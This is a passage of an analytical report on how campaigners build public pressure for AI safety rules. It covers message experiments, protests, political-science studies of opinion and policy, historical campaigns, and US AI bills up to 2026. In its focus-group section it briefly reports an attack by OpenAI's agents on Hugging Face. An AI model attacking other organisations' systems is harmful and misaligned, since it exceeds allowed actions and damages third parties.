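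This method, too, gives only relative scores, so one of the 18 messages would come first even if all of them were useless. It also relies on people to predict what would move them. Each theme had just three messages, and a single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than how it made its point, but three messages about extinction are too few to rule out a better one.

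Jobs came first in the American test but far behind the environment in the British one. These results may not conflict, because the American test had no environmental theme. The researchers' focus groups help explain why worry about jobs produces less action than one might expect. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on the labour market and substantial demand for government action. Yet AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in these countries, the puzzle that prompted the study.

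### The distraction objection

Other critics argue that if the extinction message makes people worry about a speculative disaster, those people will pay less attention to the harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection that warnings about catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, and their concern about immediate harms did not fall. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with.

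This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. But the experiments measured concern rather than action, and action takes time and money, which are limited. A parliamentary committee that devotes its one free hearing to extinction has none left for software used in hiring, even if every member cares about both. The objection could therefore still be right about legislators, newspapers and donors.

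### A real accident in place of expert warnings

Campaigners can also combine the two kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups that reacted moment by moment to a script about AI risk. The script started with present problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then covered emerging problems and future ones, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or AI threatening humanity on its own. It ended with six policies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

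In the first round, in late July 2026, the script supported the part about catastrophic risk with warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced them with an account of that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the risks, which had seemed like conjecture in the first round, now seemed real.

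The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Focus groups are also small, and these measured reactions rather than actions. Still, the result fits the idea that people need something concrete to imagine. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reached a similar conclusion from a 2023 experiment in which members of the public read short stories about AI risks.

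The share of voters who think AI could get out of control barely changed after the summer's accidents. The focus groups suggest this was partly because some voters had never heard of the accidents.

In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

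### Marches, emails and volunteers

Protests about the risks of advanced AI have been small. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, marched with other groups past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a participant's account, describes "thousands" of marchers, but PauseAI UK puts the number at around 300. The lower figure is more credible because organisers have little reason to understate a crowd. PauseAI UK still called it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI.

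The march was also not a pure test of the extinction message, because one of the other organisers, Pull the Plug, was a new group focused on existing harms. Reuters' *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026) reports that campaigners were also protesting against data centres that weekend, in two days of action coordinated by the charity Global Action Plan. Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres* (2026) also lists public classes in Scotland the following week on data centres and planning law.

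Recruitment rose when the news seemed to confirm the warnings. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined Pull the Plug after growing more alarmed over the summer about both events. She had never taken direct action before, but she soon filmed two other activists disrupting a dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking.

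| Action | Date | Number | Main concern | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March past AI companies' offices in London | February 2026 | About 300 people | Future and existing harms of AI | PauseAI UK |
| Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco | March 2026 | A few dozen to a couple of hundred people | The race to build more powerful AI | Transformer |
| Emails to Seattle's city council | By July 2026 | More than 96,000 emails | Data centres | Waging Nonviolence |
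| New PauseAI volunteers in one week | September 2026 | 681 people | Extinction | Formosa Deportiva |

These numbers are not directly comparable, because an email takes a few minutes, a march takes an afternoon, and one person can send several emails. Opponents of a data centre also have a decision to influence, such as the approval of a planning application, a zoning change or a water permit, and they can often vote out the person who makes it. In Seattle, residents wanted the council to adopt a moratorium, and it did. The marchers in London had no such decision to influence. The difference in numbers may reflect the opportunity to win as much as the message.

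The sign-ups also show a limit of the experiments, which measure how an argument affects the average reader. A movement can grow from a few very committed people even if everyone else is unmoved. Suppose one message gets 50 people in 1,000 to sign a petition, and another gets only five to act, but those five volunteer every weekend. The first message would do much better in a trial, even though the second might do more to build an organisation. It is too early to tell how many of the 681 volunteers will stay. Pull the Plug had about 300 members that autumn, nine months after its launch.

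The extinction message may move a few people to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had reportedly written online about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. One case can't show that the message caused the attack, but as Transformer points out, someone who believes superintelligent AI will kill everybody may see violence as the lesser evil.

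### The case for leading with extinction

Campaigners who lead with extinction can accept most of these findings and keep their message. They worry mainly about what people will settle for after joining a campaign. Someone who objects to a data centre's water use has little reason to keep campaigning once the company finds another way to cool it. Waging Nonviolence reports that Google's project in Uruguay went ahead after the company agreed to make it smaller and stop using water for cooling.

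A campaign can win completely and still leave the largest risk untouched. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people, opponents of a Meta data centre lost the first council vote in December 2021, but local elections then gave a majority to a party that opposed the project. The Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and the company gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands later restricted data centres of more than 70 megawatts to two sites. But Meta could still build elsewhere, and the rules did not affect what its AI systems could do.

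*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an essay from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, argues that the US government would have little difficulty stopping a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue the technology, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories. If China did not cooperate, the government could offer concessions, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. The essay says AI risk would have to be the country's first, second or perhaps third priority for the government to go this far. A voter who joined the campaign over electricity bills is unlikely to support anything so drastic.

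The average voter is not the only audience, either. ControlAI, for example, takes the extinction argument directly to legislators.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept part of this reply. They warn that campaigns about present harms could lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. But they hope the same pressure can produce tests before release, independent audits, company liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They point out that separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into a lasting environmental agenda, though they do not claim AI policy will follow the same path.

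The Engagious focus groups partly support that hope, since people who did not fear a catastrophe still backed incident reports and a kill switch. But voters would give up almost nothing under those measures, while a halt to frontier development could delay new medicines or let another country take the lead. The best message therefore depends on how strict the rules have to be. If testing and reporting would make frontier AI safe enough, campaigners can talk about children, jobs and data centres, as long as the law they ask for covers the most powerful systems. If only a halt would be enough, they need many people to believe in the risk of extinction and put it near the top of their priorities, and no experiment has yet found a message that has this effect.

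## When public opinion changes law: findings from political science

Campaigners who persuade people to act still need officeholders to respond. Political scientists have spent decades testing whether officeholders respond to public opinion, usually by comparing polls with the policies that followed. In the most famous of these studies, average Americans appeared to have almost no influence on federal policy, but later work has cast serious doubt on that result. If it were right, public pressure would do almost nothing to bring about AI regulation, however many people worried about AI. Other research suggests that public opinion has the most influence when people are paying attention to an issue.

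### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change. Gilens and Page estimated support for each change at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent the economic elite. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made each change within four years. It did so in 588 cases, or about a third.

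Gilens and Page used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor when the others stay the same. In effect, they compared proposals that the affluent and the interest groups liked equally but that average citizens liked to different degrees. If the government had more often adopted the proposals that average citizens liked more, those citizens would have appeared to have influence of their own.

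The coefficients in the table show how strongly each group's support predicts whether a policy change is adopted. For citizens and the affluent, low support means one in five people favour the change, and high support means four in five do. For interest groups, low support means five groups strongly oppose the change and none favours it, and high support means the groups strongly favour it.

| Whose support | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient alongside the other two | Chance of adoption, low support | Chance of adoption, high support |
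|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | About 30% | About 30% |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% | 47% |

Support from average citizens predicts policy adoption fairly well on its own, but it predicts almost nothing once the model includes the preferences of economic elites and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too. Journalists reported that America was an oligarchy, though the researchers had not called it one.

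### Why the result is weaker than it looks

Affluent and average citizens mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group the government is following. Across the survey questions, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error.

The best way to find out whether the affluent influence policy more than middle-income people do is to look at the proposals on which the two groups disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent prevailed 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bashir (2015) counted the same 185 disagreements and also found that the middle-income group won 47% of them.

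Those totals obscure one advantage for the affluent. The middle more often wanted things to stay as they were, and blocking a change is easier than making one. When the affluent favoured a change and the middle opposed it, the government adopted it 37% of the time, compared with 26% when the middle favoured it and the affluent opposed it. Branham and colleagues call this gap statistically significant, but it is so only in a test for an advantage to the affluent alone, which gives a 5% probability of so large a difference arising by chance. A test that allows for an advantage in either direction gives about 9%.

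Middle-income and rich people can benefit from the same decisions even when their levels of support differ. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Peter Enns gives an example in which 72% of the middle-income group want more school funding and 52% want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60% and 40% of the rich. The middle-income group supports both policies more strongly, but both groups prefer school funding, so a politician who followed either group would work on that first. Enns found this pattern throughout Gilens's data. Even where support differed by more than ten points, the correlation between the two groups' levels of support was 0.68.

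Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that this kind of representation is not enough. This matters for AI campaigners because, if voters get their way only when richer people agree with them, persuading a million more voters would not by itself change policy. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that the advantage of the affluent was small in practice. Gilens had found that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured, but that finding was based on 5.1% of the proposals. If middle-income people had had the same success rate, about 20 outcomes would have changed between 1981 and 2004.

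Bashir's simulation is poor evidence against Gilens and Page's study, although his count of wins and losses still holds. He simulated a world in which average citizens had substantial influence, and found that Gilens and Page's method would still estimate that influence as near zero in more than a fifth of trials. But he kept only about one in twenty of his simulated datasets, those that most resembled the real one, and in these the effect of average citizens was unusually weak. His code also converted the simulated outcomes to yes or no in a way that shrank every group's effect. Without these two steps, the method gives a near-zero estimate in fewer than 1% of trials.

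A newer and more damaging criticism concerns Gilens's direct comparison of rich and poor. He used only the 723 proposals on which support at the 90th and 10th income percentiles differed by more than ten points. Support from the affluent predicted adoption with a coefficient of 0.46, compared with 0.02 for support from the poor. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that selecting proposals this way could itself have produced the contrast.

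The 723 proposals fall into two sets, those that the affluent liked more than the poor did and those that the poor liked more. Within each set, the government was more likely to adopt a proposal if more poor people supported it. But it adopted proposals from the first set more often, and by definition the poor liked those less than the affluent did. Combining the sets therefore mixes many adopted proposals that had low support among the poor with many unadopted ones that had high support, and the upward trend disappears. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When Enns allowed for the difference between the sets, the coefficients were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

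Enns does not claim that this proves equal influence. In a simulation where politicians listened only to the affluent, a similar correction still made the poor look influential, because the two groups' preferences were so alike. Gilens's data therefore cannot show which income group the government follows, though they can show whether policy follows the public as a whole. In those data, Enns found that public support predicted adoption about as well as interest groups' positions did. With interest groups at the middle of their scale, his coefficients imply that moving the public from its least to its most supportive would raise the chance of adoption from about 12% to about 71%, although few real proposals are at either extreme.

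For AI, these studies leave the regulation claim possible but far from proven. A correlation between opinion and policy does not show that opinion caused policy, since politicians also persuade voters. The data also could not measure the influence of very rich people, such as the major owners of frontier AI companies. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Party can also distort representation. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes and concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent and neglected that of party.

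All sides agree that popular changes often fail. Bashir found that the government made only 47% of the changes that at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured, and 52% of those that at least 80% of affluent Americans favoured. An AI safety bill with 80% support would therefore have roughly even odds if it were typical of these proposals. It might well do worse, because pollsters mostly ask about policies already in the news.

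### Quiet politics

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed 30 studies of whether public opinion affects policy. Opinion had a measurable effect in about three-quarters of their tests and a substantial effect on policy in at least a third. The effect was larger on salient issues and usually remained when researchers accounted for interest groups and parties. Burstein later argued in *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006) that scholars had chosen issues that already interested the public. No one polls voters on most of the matters Congress decides.

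Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) describes how companies win on issues that voters rarely follow. He studied the rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely follow the rules, so politicians gain little by learning about them. Managers therefore usually got the rules they wanted, less by donating to campaigns than by lobbying and by knowing more than the legislators, who deferred to them. When voters start to follow an issue, politicians have a reason to oppose the managers, and the managers' expertise gives them less influence.

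Frontier AI has much in common with the takeovers Culpepper studied. The companies know more about their models than any legislator does, and the details that decide whether a rule works are dull. Most voters would approve of a bill requiring safety tests for all powerful models, but its effect would depend on how much computing power makes a model "powerful", who runs the tests and whether a company may release a model that fails them. Voters could force a parliament to pass the bill and then stop watching while lobbyists settled those three points. Public attention would have to last into the committee stage, and then into the years when an agency writes the detailed rules.

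### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why some popular laws have few active supporters. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. A rule that protects everyone at the expense of one industry has concentrated costs and spread-out benefits, so the industry will fight it hard and hardly anyone will campaign for it.

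In a hypothetical example, a rule on testing frontier AI costs five companies $100 million each and prevents $3.4 billion in harm to 340 million Americans. The total benefit is almost seven times the cost. But each American gains only $10, too little to justify spending an afternoon at a public hearing, while each company could spend $20 million on lobbyists and still save $80 million if they defeated the rule. The problem is worse for catastrophic risks, because nobody can identify the people who would have died in a disaster that the rule prevented.

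Such laws do pass, but Wilson thought they usually needed an entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who speaks for people who are not organised, often by publicising a scandal and putting the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety with his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him and had to apologise to him before a Senate committee. Congress passed a national traffic safety law in 1966. After such a law passes, the industry can regain influence, because the public loses interest and the new agency deals every day with the industry it regulates.

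Wilson's description fits testing and incident reporting better than it fits a halt to frontier AI. A halt would hurt not only AI companies but also businesses that use their products, patients waiting for new drugs and savers whose pension funds hold technology shares, so many more people would have a reason to object. Companies that oppose a modest rule can also argue that it would do widespread harm, for instance by ruining small firms or helping China. And a large company may welcome a rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, so industry support does not show that a rule is strict.

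### Open windows and falling demand

Passing a law can take years, even when the issue is prominent and has a determined champion. John Kingdon interviewed 247 people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s to learn why the government took up some ideas and ignored others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out and revise possible solutions. In the politics stream, elections, campaigns and the national mood change what officeholders are willing to support. A law becomes possible when the three streams come together. Kingdon called this an open window, and it often closes within months.

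Public concern can draw attention to a problem and build political support for addressing it, but someone still has to draft the law. If a serious accident made AI legislation possible tomorrow, legislators would probably pass whatever draft already existed. Campaigners who had spent all their resources on raising awareness might then see a weak proposal passed, or someone else's. Technical experts can help prepare proposals in advance, so they matter to the claim that public concern leads to regulation even if they never persuade any voters.

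In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect policy. He treated them as focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and which the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Birkland found that such events often brought an issue to Congress's attention, but that their effect on policy depended on whether an organised group was ready to use them. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress, which had argued over oil spill liability for about 14 years, passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Hurricanes did much more damage but had no comparable group pressing for change, and they changed policy less.

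Success can also reduce the demand for more. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien, one of the three researchers who counted wins for the rich and the middle, compared voters to a device that turns the heating off once a room is warm enough. He wrote the idea as a short equation:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

*P\** is the amount of policy the public wants, *P* is the amount it has, and *R* is its demand for more, which equals *P\** − *P*. If people want regulation at level 8 and have level 3, demand is 5. A law that raises regulation to 6 cuts demand to 2, even though nobody has become less worried.

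American defence spending fits this pattern. In 1980, more than half of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, said the country spent too little on defence. By 1982, Ronald Reagan had begun a large military build-up, which gave voters much of what they had asked for, and less than a third still said so.

Polls measure *R* when they ask whether the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, and about two-thirds of Americans say it has. That share could fall after a weak law if people heard that Congress had acted but did not read the details. Campaigners who accept a weak bill as a first step therefore risk losing the public pressure they need for the second step. But if AI becomes more dangerous, people will want more regulation than before, and demand could recover without any campaign. The thermostat also works poorly on obscure subjects, because voters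 cannot react to a policy they have not noticed.

### Earth Day and the laws of the 1970s

The American environmental laws of the early 1970s are the best precedent for people who hope that mass concern will lead to regulation of an industry. On 22 April 1970, about 20 million people, a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day. The Environmental Protection Agency opened that December, and Richard Nixon signed the Clean Air Act amendments on the last day of the year. The Senate had passed its version 73 to 0, and only one member of the House had voted against the House version. The law required carmakers to cut some of the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within about five years, which they said they did not yet know how to do. In 1972, Congress overrode Nixon's veto to pass the Clean Water Act.

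Public concern about pollution had become salient by then. When Gallup asked Americans to choose the three national problems that most needed the government's attention, 17% included air and water pollution in 1965 and 53% did in 1970. An oil spill that covered beaches at Santa Barbara, California, and a fire on Ohio's polluted Cuyahoga River, both in 1969, contributed to the increase. Respondents had to choose pollution over other problems, and AI has done badly in polls that require that kind of choice.

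The other conditions were present too. Congress had passed weaker air pollution laws in 1963 and 1967, so its specialists knew what had failed and had stronger proposals ready. Nixon expected that he might face Senator Edmund Muskie, the Clean Air Act's leading author, in the 1972 election, and neither man wanted to look weaker on the environment than the other. Politicians also had evidence that they could lose their seats over the issue. In 1970, the organisers of Earth Day named a "Dirty Dozen" of congressmen with poor environmental records, and seven of the twelve lost.

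Earth Day deserves only part of the credit. Nixon had signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, on 1 January 1970, almost four months before the demonstrations. Earth Day both resulted from rising concern and added to it. Carmakers kept resisting after the law passed. The government postponed the 1975 deadline for exhaust emissions several times, although most new American cars that year did have catalytic converters, which remove much of the pollution from exhaust. As the thermostat model would predict, the share of people in the General Social Survey who thought the country spent too little on the environment fell from about 60% in 1973 to about half in 1980, then rose again under Reagan, who wanted to weaken the rules.

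A law on testing frontier AI could follow this route, because it would place the costs on a few large companies and governments could enforce it at home without waiting for other countries. But the public cannot perceive the risks of frontier AI as directly as Americans in 1970 could smell the pollution that the earlier law was meant to reduce.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign was large and popular, but it never won the policy it sought. In 1980, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York, and in November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held referendums on them. Support in polls was regularly 70% or more. Campaigners for a pause in AI often cite the freeze campaign because it too was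 a mass movement against a technology that could kill everyone.

The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a modified one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution did not bind President Reagan, who opposed it. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with up to ten nuclear warheads. On 31 October 1983, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside. *The Day After*, the television film that Trippenbach and colleagues credit with mobilising the public, did not air until three weeks later. In 1984, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

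The nuclear freeze campaign had public concern, visible action and an easily understood demand. But a mutual freeze required a treaty, which only the president could negotiate and which needed Soviet consent, so Congress could not carry it out alone. Many Americans who favoured a freeze withdrew their support when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or gain an advantage. For most supporters, the freeze did not outweigh other issues when they voted, and members of the House could please them with a resolution while still funding the missiles.

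The nuclear freeze movement may have had some effect later. Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the protesters and how much to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The treaty went further than a freeze in one way, because it required both countries to destroy weapons rather than limit their number. If public pressure contributed, it did so by changing what Reagan was willing to negotiate, years after Congress had turned the campaign down.

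A halt to frontier AI resembles the nuclear freeze more than the Clean Air Act. The United States could stop its own companies, but stopping the race would require an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides complied. AI campaigners have one advantage over the freeze movement, because Congress can regulate private companies by ordinary law, whereas the freeze was a dispute about the government's own weapons.

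### Background checks in 2013

In April 2013, a proposal to extend background checks to gun sales at gun shows and over the internet failed in the US Senate, although around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported checks on all buyers. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, had proposed it after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut on 14 December 2012. The vote was 54 to 46 in favor, but the proposal needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the Senate procedure that lets a minority block most bills. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the proposal but voted no so that he could bring it back later.

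Most of Kingdon's conditions were in place. A terrible event had drawn attention to the problem, a moderate bill was ready and the president was campaigning for it. But when Gallup asked Americans in April 2013 to name the country's most important problem, only 4% mentioned guns. People who opposed gun control also cared more. In a Pew survey that January, 23% of those who put gun rights first had ever given money to an organisation involved in the issue, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first. A senator from a rural state had reason to think that the bill's opponents would remember his vote much longer than its supporters would.

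The 90% figure also overstated support for the bill. When Pew asked about the Senate vote a few days later, 47% of Americans were disappointed or angry that the bill had failed, and 39% were relieved or very happy. Many people who liked background checks in principle evidently did not want this bill, or did not trust the politicians behind it. The majorities of more than 80% who agree with statements about AI safety in polls could shrink in the same way once a real bill had a sponsor and an opposing campaign.

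State legislatures had no such 60-vote rule, and several acted within months. Connecticut, New York, Maryland and Colorado all tightened their gun laws in 2013. In Colorado, opponents then forced recall elections that removed two state senators who had voted for the new laws. Congress did not act until June 2022, after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas. Its law required closer checks on buyers under 21 but did not extend checks to all private sales.

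Like supporters of gun control, supporters of AI rules face a procedural barrier in the Senate, and most of the people who agree with them care more about other issues. But they have not faced opponents like gun owners, millions of ordinary voters who will punish a politician for a single vote. The AI industry's main strengths are money and expertise, which are most useful when the public is paying little attention.

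## AI laws in US statehouses and Congress, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the safety of frontier AI, while Congress had passed none. Public concern helped put AI on legislators' agendas and probably helped stop Congress from overriding the states. It does much less to explain which safety bills became law, because polls showed majority support for regulation both when bills passed and when they failed.

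### Officials before and after ChatGPT

Local officials in the US became much more supportive of regulating AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and to 504 a year later. Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

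Increases this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey does not show that worried voters caused them. Officials could try ChatGPT themselves and read the same news as everyone else, so they may have changed their minds along with the public rather than in response to it. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences in the same period. A stronger test would check whether officials' views changed most where residents had become most worried.

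These officials also had little at stake. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. An official who will never vote on a frontier AI bill risks no more by favouring regulation than anyone else who answers a poll. The survey is good evidence that officeholders came to share the public's beliefs, but we can infer little from it about their political will.

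Members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023 and enacted 14, many of them on narrow subjects such as deepfakes in political advertising. In 2025 the states' total reached 1,134 bills, of which 131 became law, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The two counts may define an AI bill differently, but that could hardly explain a sixfold increase.

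In the US Senate, Schumer organised nine forums on AI that were closed to the public and the press. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bipartisan bills on political deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and privacy later failed partly because this secrecy meant few outsiders understood the proposals or why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Congress also held public hearings on AI in 2023 that produced no safety law.

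### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first American bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI to reach a governor. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. The table compares it with three later bills.

| Bill | Main duties of the largest developers | Time to report a serious incident | Outcome |
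|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | 72 hours | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The governor signed it in September 2025 |
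| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and answer to a new state office | 72 hours | The governor signed it in December 2025, with changes |
| Utah's HB 286 | Publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan; protect whistleblowers | 15 days | It died in the legislature in 2026 |

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins. Polls by the AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported it in the summer of 2024. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and described it differently to respondents, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Governor Gavin Newsom could therefore cite a poll in support of either signing or vetoing the bill, and few voters knew enough about it to challenge him.

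OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. That month he also signed bills against sexual deepfakes and deceptive election deepfakes, harms voters could easily picture.

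Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 follows that advice and leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

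The two bills are useful to compare because they had the same sponsor, legislature and governor. National poll results on regulation changed little between them, so rising concern does not explain the different outcomes well. The second bill asked for less, met weaker opposition from companies and had an expert report supporting it. Public support may still have made it awkward for Newsom to veto two safety bills in a row, though there is no way to know what he would have done without that support.

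SB 53 also illustrates the disagreement between Grace and MIRI about how good a law has to be. It is a start by Grace's standard but an ineffective compromise by MIRI's, because a developer that publishes its safety plan and reports its accidents on time can still release a model that its own staff consider dangerous.

### The 99 to 1 vote

While Wiener's second bill was moving through the legislature, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included the moratorium, by a single vote. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

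Concern about children was a major reason the moratorium failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican, feared that it would weaken protection for children online and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. She agreed with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support. Once the moratorium was bound to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it, so the Senate was much less united than the vote count suggests. The law firm Jones Walker writes in *AI After The Midterms* (2026) that the senators had not suddenly agreed on AI policy.

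The moratorium's opponents also had the easier task, since they only had to keep a provision out of a bill. But their victory helped laws that had little to do with children. If the original moratorium had passed, California probably could not have enforced SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks that Newsom signed three months after the moratorium's defeat. Worry about present harms thus protected that law, much as Trippenbach and colleagues hoped it might.

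In November 2025, Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left the language out of the annual defence bill after members of both parties resisted. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

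An executive order is much weaker than a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. The White House published a framework for federal legislation in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of these measures was a statute, and EPIC contested each one.

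Pressure from Washington may still have had an effect in Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued the state, and Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the law had been enforced. The new version relies mainly on notifying people, and EPIC said it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

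### New York, Illinois and Utah

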